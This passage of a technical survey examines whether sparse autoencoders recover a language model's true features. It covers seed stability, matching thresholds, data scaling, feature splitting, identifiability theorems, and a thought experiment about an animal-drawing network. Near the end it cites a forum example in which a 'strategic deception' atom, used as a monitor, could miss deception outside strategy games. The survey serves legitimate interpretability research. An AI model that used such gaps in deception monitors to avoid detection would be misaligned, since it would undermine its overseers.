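None of the 200 runs achieved this, although the reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 per cent of the signal. The codes had between 10 and 28 times too many active atoms. With half the pairs nested and 256 atoms, the averages were:

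| Penalty λ | Median cosine of the best atom for each feature | Features with an atom above 0.90 | Active atoms relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 13 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 12 times |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 13 times |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 19 times |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 20 times |

Random atoms would give a median cosine of about a third, so the SAEs had learned something about the features. Across all 200 runs, 215 of the 51,200 possible matches met the 0.95 criterion, and 44 runs had at least one such match. Plascencia's conclusion that no learned atom comes close to any true feature is therefore too strong. Doubling the dictionary to 512 atoms, with λ = 0.001, raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

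Another 3,300 runs used small random batches, as is usual in practice, and covered all 165 combinations in the plan. Again, none recovered the full dictionary, and the best combination matched 4.6 per cent of the features. Many of these runs had little chance of success. In 1,100 of them the dictionary had only 128 atoms, too few for 256 features. Most of the others included nested pairs, for which even the best solution may not be the true dictionary. The remaining 200 small-batch runs had enough atoms and no nesting, as did 20 runs from the main protocol. None of these recovered the dictionary either, so nesting can't be the whole explanation.

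Two checks used the combination with the highest median cosine. Doubling the number of updates raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729, so slow training is an unlikely explanation there. Small batches gave nearly the same median, 0.739, so training on the whole sample wasn't the cause. The 20 random starts also ended with almost equal losses, which is evidence against a few unlucky starts but not against a poor optimum that nearly all of them reach.

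The other causes remain possible. A feature outside the nested pairs occurs in about 8,000 training samples, so too little data seems an unlikely cause, but Plascencia didn't vary the sample size or run another algorithm on the same data. He also didn't evaluate the objective at the true dictionary or start training from it.

A rough calculation suggests that the encoder is an important part of the problem. Without nesting, the true codes have an average L1 norm of 12, so the true dictionary with exact codes has a loss of 0.12 at λ = 0.01. A dictionary made of perpendicular directions and their opposites can reconstruct every input exactly with a ReLU, but half its atoms are active and its loss is higher, at about 0.27.

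But a one-layer encoder can't compute those codes. If it uses the true atoms as weights and a threshold of 1, interference activates about eight wrong atoms per sample and keeps one or two of the right ones from activating. A single missing feature adds about 0.5 to the loss, so the dense solution probably has the lower loss. The trained SAEs had 48 per cent of their atoms active in this setting, close to the half that the dense solution would use. Scoring the true dictionary with a fitted encoder would test this explanation.

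The setting also makes recovery difficult because the number of active features is 12.5 per cent of the number of dimensions, which causes strong interference. In Choi and colleagues' easiest setting, which also had four features per dimension, the figure was 8 per cent, and a ReLU SAE recovered the dictionary almost perfectly. Plascencia also tested only one random dictionary and one SAE design. TopK SAEs have succeeded on small artificial data sets, and on Tang and colleagues' benchmark they recovered most of the features that ReLU SAEs missed. Plascencia's results show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the features, but they don't show that SAEs in general fail.

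### Replacing the count in nonlinear models

The theorem on structural sparsity compares the number of non-zero entries in two Jacobians. Gradient descent can't minimise that number directly, because changing an entry from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the number of non-zero entries. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother function instead, which can lead to a different solution.

The most common replacement is an L1 penalty on the entries. Suppose two independent standard Gaussian factors produce

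x₁ = z₁,  x₂ = 3z₁ + z₂,  x₃ = 0.5z₂.

The Jacobian has four non-zero entries, and their absolute values sum to 5.5. Rotating the factors so that x₂ depends on only one of them gives

x₁ = 0.95y₁ − 0.32y₂,  x₂ = 3.16y₁,  x₃ = 0.16y₁ + 0.47y₂.

This has five non-zero entries, but the sum is only 5.06. Minimizing the number of non-zero entries would select the true factors, but minimizing the L1 penalty selects the rotated ones, even with unlimited data and perfect training. As in the multi-task method, the penalty works only if the features have a fixed scale.

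Learned masks come closer to counting the links between variables. The model gives each possible link a probability of being switched on, and training adjusts these probabilities along with the strengths of the links. The expected number of links is the sum of the probabilities, so it changes smoothly and doesn't depend on the strengths. Lachapelle and colleagues used such masks in their work on mechanism sparsity.

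However, a mask can make local optima more of a problem. A link that is almost always off receives little training signal, so an early mistake may be hard to reverse. In the rotated solution above, switching off any one of the five links makes the fit worse. To reach the true factors, training would have to simultaneously switch on the link from y₂ to x₂, switch off two others and adjust the remaining strengths.

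## Whether the same features return across seeds, sizes and datasets

Since nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network, researchers often test an SAE by training a second one with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They then match the atoms of the two SAEs and count the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Other tests change the dictionary size or the training data instead.

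### What counts as the same feature

Most studies count two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. In hundreds of dimensions, such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, but the two atoms can still differ a lot. For example, if atom B lies halfway between two perpendicular atoms, A and C, it matches both of them, even though A and C don't match each other.

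When A and C both match B, the count depends on the matching rule. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both A and C as having returned. One-to-one matching allows B only one match, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. An exclusive rule discards both pairs because B has more than one candidate above the threshold. Under this rule, lowering the threshold can reduce the count, since more atoms then have more than one candidate.

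In practice, the choice between the first two rules makes little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules selected almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.98. The threshold matters more, because the same value can be strict for one network and lenient for another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that an atom from a larger SAE usually adds new information to a smaller one when the similarity is below about 0.7 for GPT-2, a small language model, but below 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

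Researchers can also compare atoms by correlating their activation strengths over many texts. This correlation can disagree with the cosine similarity of the atoms' directions, because the encoder decides when an atom is active and the decoder sets its direction. For GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 atoms, Leask and colleagues found that the two measures agreed closely for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (R² = 0.87).

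### Different seeds, different features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. It uses a strict test, matching encoder and decoder weights separately and counting a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs with 131,000 atoms on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with about 33,000 atoms on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent were shared.

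Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the atoms in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. If each atom independently had a 58 per cent chance of having no match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1 per cent would have no match in any of them. So some atoms are much less repeatable than others, which can't be seen from a single average.

Overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. It fell when the dictionary or k grew, and rose with longer training. Some of the unmatched atoms still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted its activity with 87 per cent accuracy. Yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A convincing explanation of an atom is therefore weak evidence that the atom will appear in another SAE.

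Gerasimov and colleagues measured repeatability for each atom separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on layer 7 of GPT-2 and recorded how often each atom of one SAE had a match in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent. They call an atom stable if it returns in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5 per cent. The results depended on the type of SAE:

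| SAE type | Active atoms per input | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each atom) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE with 91 active atoms is more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, though both explain about the same amount of variance. This fits Leask and colleagues' earlier finding that 94 per cent of atoms had matches between ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2. But greater stability doesn't mean that ReLU SAEs find better features, since TopK SAEs came much closer to the true dictionary in Song and colleagues' small artificial test.

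A comparison between SAEs can also overstate agreement if they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similar atoms in two of those SAEs may therefore partly reflect their common starting point.

### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

An atom that does not return may be noise, or it may be one of many ways to describe a part of the activation space that every SAE covers. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable atoms. They found that the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one SAE approximated the unstable atoms in another almost as well as they approximated those in the first.

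The shared region is fairly large, however. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable atoms occupy about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. A random subspace covering 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

An artificial example shows how the mechanism can work. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition gives a reason to expect this, because it fails for three or more atoms in a plane when k is at least 2. On average, 1.6 of the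 20 features are active in each sample, so many samples contain combinations that other directions in the plane can reproduce equally well.

In GPT-2, removing unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to compensate for their lower frequency. The unstable atoms often responded to spelling. Among atoms with reasonably accurate explanations, 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable atoms contained the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

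As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few atoms were stable, but many still received high interpretability scores. Repeating the training therefore revealed a problem that the explanations alone would not have shown.

### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, as well as a weaker one that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to choose the same partner, however dissimilar it is. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

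| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million activations, when most atoms still had no strict match. Having the same partner is also weak evidence of a shared feature without a similarity threshold. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first atom responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

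Two details of the experiment make it hard to isolate the effect of data. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Used once, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the smaller runs may also have had less training. The runs probably also shared a seed, because the matched atoms in two of the three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely with different starting weights. A shared seed could inflate the same-partner figures, because both atoms in a pair may still resemble the weights they started from.

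Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as a sample grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge to the same atoms as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, and both assumptions are in doubt. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

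### Features that split as dictionaries grow

Changing the dictionary size raises a different problem, because a larger SAE may describe the same information more finely, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have one atom for base64-encoded text, while a larger one has separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

Leask and colleagues studied whether features return across sizes by moving atoms from a 1,536-atom SAE into a 768-atom one, both on GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 atoms, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. Adding these atoms usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The larger SAE's other atoms mostly repeated information that the smaller one already had.

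Some atoms in the larger SAE resembled several atoms in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one atom for each colour and each shape has six atoms and needs two active to describe a coloured shape, while a dictionary with one atom for each combination has nine and needs only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" atom over separate "blue" and "square" atoms once the dictionary is large enough.

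Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE, to express each atom as a combination of about four simpler directions. It split an atom for Albert Einstein, for instance, into directions including science, famous people and Germany. These combinations explained 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features.

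### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of true atoms could still underlie this variation. They assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M, with non-negative strengths. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry property, so different K-sparse codes have clearly different outputs.

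Their first theorem compares this dictionary with rivals of any size m and sparsity k that meet the same condition. It requires rich codes, which means that for every set of K atoms, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the codes that use them. If a rival reproduces every representation exactly, then:

- it can't have k < K;
- if m < M, it must have k ≥ 2K;
- if m = M and k = K, it is the true dictionary, apart from the order of its atoms.

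Hillar and Sommer's theorem already covered the third case. The second is new and relies on counting. Any K true atoms lie in the span of some k rival atoms, so together they use at most k of them. But any 2K true atoms are independent, so they use at least 2K rival atoms. Peng and colleagues use these two facts to show that when k is below 2K, each true atom can be matched to its own rival atom, so m can't be smaller than M. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms per input.

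The requirement of rich codes rules out Leask and colleagues' composite features. A single atom can represent the sum of "blue" and "square" if the two always have the same strength. But if their strengths vary independently, the sums fill part of a plane, which a single direction can't cover. So the disagreement depends partly on how the strengths of concepts vary in real networks. Like Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this theorem needs every combination of K atoms to occur, which is unrealistic.

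The second result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that use the i-th most common atom, and let the tail mass T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m-th. An SAE with m atoms, the correct k and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. It recovers both the atom's direction and the inputs on which it is active, to any chosen accuracy short of perfect, although higher accuracy requires a larger C. The reason is that leaving out the rare atoms costs an amount proportional to the tail mass. A near-optimal dictionary can't have a much larger error, so it can't misrepresent an atom that is common enough to cost more than that.

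Suppose that, after the first few ranks, pᵢ = c/i². The tail mass is then about c/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). If C were 1, an SAE with 4,096 atoms would be certain to recover the 64 most common true atoms, and one with 16,384 would recover 128. With pᵢ = c/i and a million true atoms, the tail mass beyond 4,096 is about 5.5c, which is more than the share of the most common atom, so the theorem would not guarantee the recovery of any atom.

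The proof's actual constant C exceeds 10⁷⁷ when K = 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE of practical size. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The experiments on real models are therefore better seen as tests of a general pattern than of the theorem's numbers.

A third theorem covers parent features that are active whenever one of their children is. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has atoms that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child, though it doesn't determine their directions. The theorem assumes that a child can be strong while its parent is arbitrarily weak. This excludes the rewriting behind feature absorption, because that rewriting would then need negative codes.

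### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The embeddings came from two models that each turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

The first test was whether features in small SAEs return in all larger ones. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73 per cent of the Gemini atoms and 69 per cent of the Nemotron atoms had a match by direction in each of the five larger SAEs. Comparing activations instead gave 60 and 66 per cent.

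The second test compared SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of their atoms matched. Some of the collections overlapped, which may account for the higher figures. The researchers compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of these directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent, so similarity between the collections can't fully explain the agreement between the SAEs.

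The third test used known hierarchies, such as cities within countries and continents. On average, single atoms identified the categories at each level best in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. Some parent features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. For example, one parent feature was words beginning with A, which included groups beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 512 atoms, the best atom for this feature was active on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of the four groups. With 2,048 atoms, the best atom was active on 24 to 39 per cent of the words in three of the groups. With 131,072 atoms, the best atom was active on at least 93 per cent in all four.

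Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of pets. An SAE with room for one atom learns a general "pet" direction. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no atom is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. However, the dip disappeared when they raised k, the limit on active atoms, to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the value used in the largest ones. The smaller SAEs had originally used a smaller k, so the splitting may have come mainly from setting k too low.

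### How far the results conflict

Much of the conflict disappears when one compares like with like. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with another seed:

| Atoms | Matched in the SAE with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

At 32,768 atoms, 54 per cent returned with another seed. Paulo and Belrose found 42 per cent for SAEs of the same size, under a stricter matching rule. In both studies, the share of repeatable atoms fell as dictionaries grew, but the number of repeatable atoms in the table rose from 470 to 17,856.

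The remaining difference may come partly from the type of model. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, studied the activations of language-model layers at individual tokens. Many unstable atoms in GPT-2 responded to word fragments, which there is less reason to represent in an embedding of a whole text. But no experiment has changed only the type of model, and Peng and colleagues leave language-model layers for future work.

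The sparsity setting also affects how often features return. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 80 reduced the share of stable atoms from 62 to 50 per cent. When Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 atoms, the share that returned in every larger SAE fell from 73 to 59 per cent, even though the new k was closer to those of the larger SAEs. A small k therefore makes features more repeatable in both kinds of model, but it may also cause parent features to split.

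An atom's frequency probably explains more than either. For SAEs with between 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, Peng and colleagues compared random atoms that returned in all larger SAEs with random atoms that did not, and the returning atom was active more often in 80 to 92 per cent of pairs. In GPT-2, stable atoms were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern, although some unmatched atoms were active more often than the fully matched ones.

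The recovery principle predicts that common features will return first, but this pattern is only moderate evidence for the principle. Rare features receive less training signal, so optimisation alone could make them less repeatable, whether or not the network has a fixed set of true atoms.

### Repeatable but wrong

Ground-truth identifiability implies run-to-run identifiability, so comparing runs is a necessary check. When runs disagree, either the optimum isn't unique or training hasn't reached it. But the disagreement doesn't show that a particular unmatched atom is spurious, because two SAEs that are too small to learn the whole true dictionary may each have found a different part of it.

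A method can return the same features on every run without recovering the true factors. PCA, for example, always gives the same directions on the same data, apart from their signs, as long as no two of them have equal variance. Suppose two independent factors with variance 1 act along directions 45 degrees apart. The first principal component lies halfway between them, and the second is perpendicular to it, so both components mix the two factors. The first still has a cosine of 0.92 with each true direction, well above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

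Changing the data is a stronger test. If the variance of one factor rises to 4, PCA's first component turns about 15 degrees towards that factor, even though the true directions haven't changed. This helps explain why so few PCA directions matched across Peng and colleagues' collections. But new data won't expose an error that the training objective produces on every data set. Feature absorption, for example, may lead every well-trained SAE with an L1 penalty to learn the same wrong atom for "snake", because the word begins with S in any English text.

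## Whether recovered atoms are the model's real features

An atom can return in every training run and still be open to different interpretations. Researchers who call it one of the model's real features may mean any of three things:

| Meaning | Example | What an identifiability theorem could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data factor: a variable that helped to generate the data | Whether a text is in French | That the atom matches the factor, if the theorem covers the whole path from factors to activations |
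| Sparse unit: an atom of the only dictionary that describes the activations sparsely | A direction that every equally good dictionary contains | That no rival dictionary of the same size and sparsity exists, if one such dictionary fits at all |
| Working variable: a quantity that the network's later layers use | A number that raises the probability of French words | Nothing, if the theorem concerns only the activations |

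The last row holds because an SAE learns only from activations. Suppose we keep a network's first 12 layers and replace the later ones with layers that ignore everything except the length of the text. The activations at layer 12 stay the same, so the best dictionary for them also stays the same, but most of the quantities that the old layers used no longer have any effect. A theorem about the activations applies equally to both networks, so evidence about working variables has to involve the later layers.

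### Why trained predictors agree up to a linear map

The argument that atoms match the factors behind the data combines three results. Ideally trained networks have the same representation up to a linear map. Under further assumptions, a linear map also relates that representation to these factors. Sparse coding may then recover the factors by undoing this second map.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the first result for models that give each output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In a language model, f(x) is the last-layer representation of the text so far, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for a possible next token y. Applying any invertible matrix to f and compensating in g leaves every prediction unchanged. The proof shows that this is the only freedom:

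1. Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens A and B is then the same in both.
2. Taking logarithms removes the normalising constant and leaves (g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x).
3. If the representations have M dimensions, M pairs of tokens give M such equations. As long as the difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, solving the equations gives f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every text.

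The independence requirement, called the diversity condition, can hold for an M-dimensional representation only if the model has at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes and a 2,048-dimensional representation does not.

The theorem establishes only run-to-run identifiability, and it assumes exactly equal probabilities. Nelson and colleagues cite a result by Nielsen and co-authors that two models can have different representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token distributions is very small. This matters because training reduces that divergence.

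A further limit is that the theorem covers only the last layer, whereas most SAEs are trained on earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result for those layers. If a network's outputs are identifiable, and its later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, two runs have the same earlier representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of at most

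ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The bound grows quickly. A distortion of 1 per cent already gives 0.14cΔ, and a distortion by a factor of two gives 1.73cΔ. If the later layers ignore some differences between activations completely, as they may when part of a text no longer matters for the prediction, the theorem doesn't apply.

### From the representation to the data's factors

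Connecting a model's representation to the factors behind its data requires assumptions about how the data arose. For classifiers, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and form clusters that correspond to the classes, and that an unknown nonlinear function turns them into data. Under these assumptions, if the classifier minimises its loss perfectly, its representation is a linear function of the factors. If the representation also has length 1, that function is a rotation or reflection.

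Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine this theorem with sparse coding. If the representation is y = Φz, where z contains the factors and Φ is an unknown matrix, sparse coding should recover z up to order and scale, even when there are more factors than dimensions. For a known Φ, compressed sensing theory requires roughly

M > K log(N/K),

up to a constant, where M is the number of dimensions, N the number of factors and K the largest number active at once. With a million factors and 40 active, the right-hand side is about 405, so 768 dimensions might be enough. With 100 active it is about 921. When Φ is unknown, one also needs a uniqueness theorem for dictionaries, with all its conditions on supports and noise.

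The results don't yet form a complete proof because their assumptions conflict. The classifier theorem assumes as many dimensions as factors, which rules out superposition. It also assumes the factors lie on a sphere, where a random point almost never has a coordinate equal to zero, but sparse coding needs most coordinates to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a different second step, designed for language models. They assume that discrete concepts with any causal relations generate both the text and the next token. Under their conditions,

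f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The vector in brackets contains the log-probability, given the text, of every possible combination of concepts. The result requires the diversity condition, and the text and next token together must almost determine the concepts. To keep the error small, the probabilities of the concepts must also differ little between the tokens used in the proof, and must hardly change depending on which of these tokens is added to the text.

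This theorem allows many more combinations than dimensions, but it is a poor starting point for sparse coding. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and nothing makes the vector of log-probabilities sparse. If a text makes one combination almost certain, its log-probability is close to 0, while those of the others are large negative numbers. In addition, the proof requires certain differences between tokens to be small, and the matrix A is built from those differences, so the assumption that limits the error also weakens the link to the concepts.

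Some direct evidence supports linearity. Klindt and colleagues added an image model's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the representation of a picture showing both. Across ten such examples, the similarity was well above a baseline, but adding the images' pixels did not produce this result. They also discuss a known weakness of a purely additive code. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent something besides the four separate concepts.

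Since the true factors are unknown in real data, Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability as a substitute, assuming that a true factor is easier to interpret than a mixture. In one experiment they review, people had to find the word that didn't belong in a list. They succeeded 57 per cent of the time with lists based on ordinary word vectors and 71 per cent with lists based on sparse codes. However, the right answer can depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the word that doesn't belong is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many atoms from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights also received high interpretability scores.

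To show that an atom matches a data factor, researchers therefore need data in which they know the factor and can vary it separately from the others. The atom should change with the factor and stay the same when other factors change, including on data unlike the SAE's training set. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing atoms with linear probes. If concepts are linear in the representation, a good probe gives a rough estimate of how well a single direction can detect a concept.

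### Whether a sparse linear model is true

The claim that atoms are sparse units doesn't require factors in the outside world, but it is guaranteed only under certain conditions. If the activations are sparse combinations of atoms from a suitable dictionary, and the data are rich enough, that dictionary is unique. The theorems don't show that the activations have this form. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write of recovering the true features "if such features exist".

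Recovered atoms can differ from the model's real features when a feature isn't a single direction. Klindt and colleagues give the pose of an object as an example of a variable that doesn't fit on a straight line. Suppose a network represents an object's rotation θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that the rotations form a circle. Twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart, with one active at a time, come within 15 degrees of every point and leave an average of about 2 per cent of the squared length unexplained. The atoms would be easy to interpret, as "turned by 30 degrees" or "turned by 60 degrees". But if all rotations are equally common, turning the whole dictionary by 10 degrees gives an equally good solution with different atoms, so the data determine the circle and the plane that contains it but not the individual atoms.

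Something similar seems to happen in trained SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhalla and co-authors in which some SAEs represented a curved set of activations with a group of atoms whose combinations cover the whole set, while others divided it into small regions with an atom for each. In the second case, one can easily mistake a region for a separate concept.

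*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs with frozen, randomly initialised encoders and decoders. According to Hoang and colleagues, these did about as well as fully trained SAEs at editing the model's behaviour and at detecting concepts from a few atoms. A random direction isn't a unit of any special sparse description, so success in these tests is weak evidence that a trained atom is one. Trained atoms may still do better than random ones on other tests.

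Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries doesn't assume that true features exist. Even data with no sparse structure has a best dictionary, so finding one doesn't show that the sparse model is true. The analysis explains absorption, splitting, and pairs of opposite atoms that are active on many inputs as effects of the objective. The pairs arise because the objective allows only non-negative codes, so a variable that takes both positive and negative values needs two atoms, and it would be a mistake to count these as separate features.

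On this account, an atom still provides information, but mainly about how the activations are distributed. In the circle example, widening the dictionary eventually gives every rotation in the data set its own atom. The final dictionary may then be unique, but none of its atoms represents rotation itself.

Another option is to change the model so that the assumption holds. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and co-authors that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE, so that the activations become sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular atoms. This makes a unique code much easier to recover. But the result applies to the modified network, and the original may have represented the same information differently.

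A claim about sparse units therefore needs more than agreement between runs. The dictionary should also reconstruct new activations almost exactly, and do so better than models with the same number of free parameters that allow curves or larger subspaces. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, which is reasonable when these tests have not been done.

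### A network that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online discussion among interpretability researchers shows how a dictionary can be unique without containing the variables the network uses. A hypothetical network draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers and have no variable for "giraffe".

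Now suppose that users ask for 1,000 species, and the network draws each species the same way every time. The activations in the second half are then 1,000 points in a 50-dimensional space. Describing an animal by its attributes takes up to 50 active directions, while a dictionary with one atom per species needs only one. If no two species have proportional attributes, the dictionary theorem for k = 1 applies exactly, and the atoms for "giraffe", "elephant" and the other species are the only solution, apart from their order and scale. These atoms are sparse units, and they are also data factors because each request names a species, but the later layers compute with attributes such as furriness and tail length.

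Simple interventions wouldn't reveal this. Removing the giraffe atom removes the giraffe, and putting the elephant atom in its place produces an elephant. The giraffe atom could meet all three of Barez and colleagues' criteria for a meaningful feature: removing it should remove the concept (necessity), activating it should produce the concept (sufficiency), and its effects should match the concept (specificity).

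The two descriptions make different predictions only for combinations outside the dictionary. If someone averages the activations for a giraffe and an elephant, the network draws one animal with intermediate attributes. If someone sets the fifty numbers to suitable values, it draws a unicorn, even if nobody has asked for one before and the dictionary has no unicorn atom. Attributes explain these results, but a list of species does not.

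One objection is that language models perform many tasks, only a few of which are relevant to any given text. Suppose there are 200 tasks like drawing animals, each with fifty attributes and 1,000 common cases. One atom per attribute makes 10,000 atoms, while one per case makes 200,000. An SAE with 16,384 atoms has room only for the attributes, which are sparse overall because most tasks are inactive. The objection is fair, but it makes the outcome depend on the SAE's settings. Describing an input by its attributes takes about fifty active atoms, so a limit of 32 active atoms would rule out an exact description, and a much larger dictionary could have an atom for each case instead.

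The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a model's features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without the data set. For example, if a model never saw Wikipedia in training, an SAE trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles might still find an atom for Wikipedia's citation style. The atom would describe a pattern in the new data that had no dedicated direction in the model.

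In another of the post's examples, an SAE trained on activations from strategy games finds an atom for "strategic deception", but the model uses a more general variable for power dynamics. A monitor based on the atom would detect deception in those games but could miss it elsewhere. The post proposes a test in which someone tries to tell five SAE features from five made-up ones, using the weights and single prompts but no data set.

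### Predicting effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights in this way, though without the made-up features. They multiply an atom's direction by the model's output weights to score every token in the vocabulary. They count an atom as semantic if a few tokens dominate the scores and the ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning. On average across layers, about a quarter of the atoms in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed.

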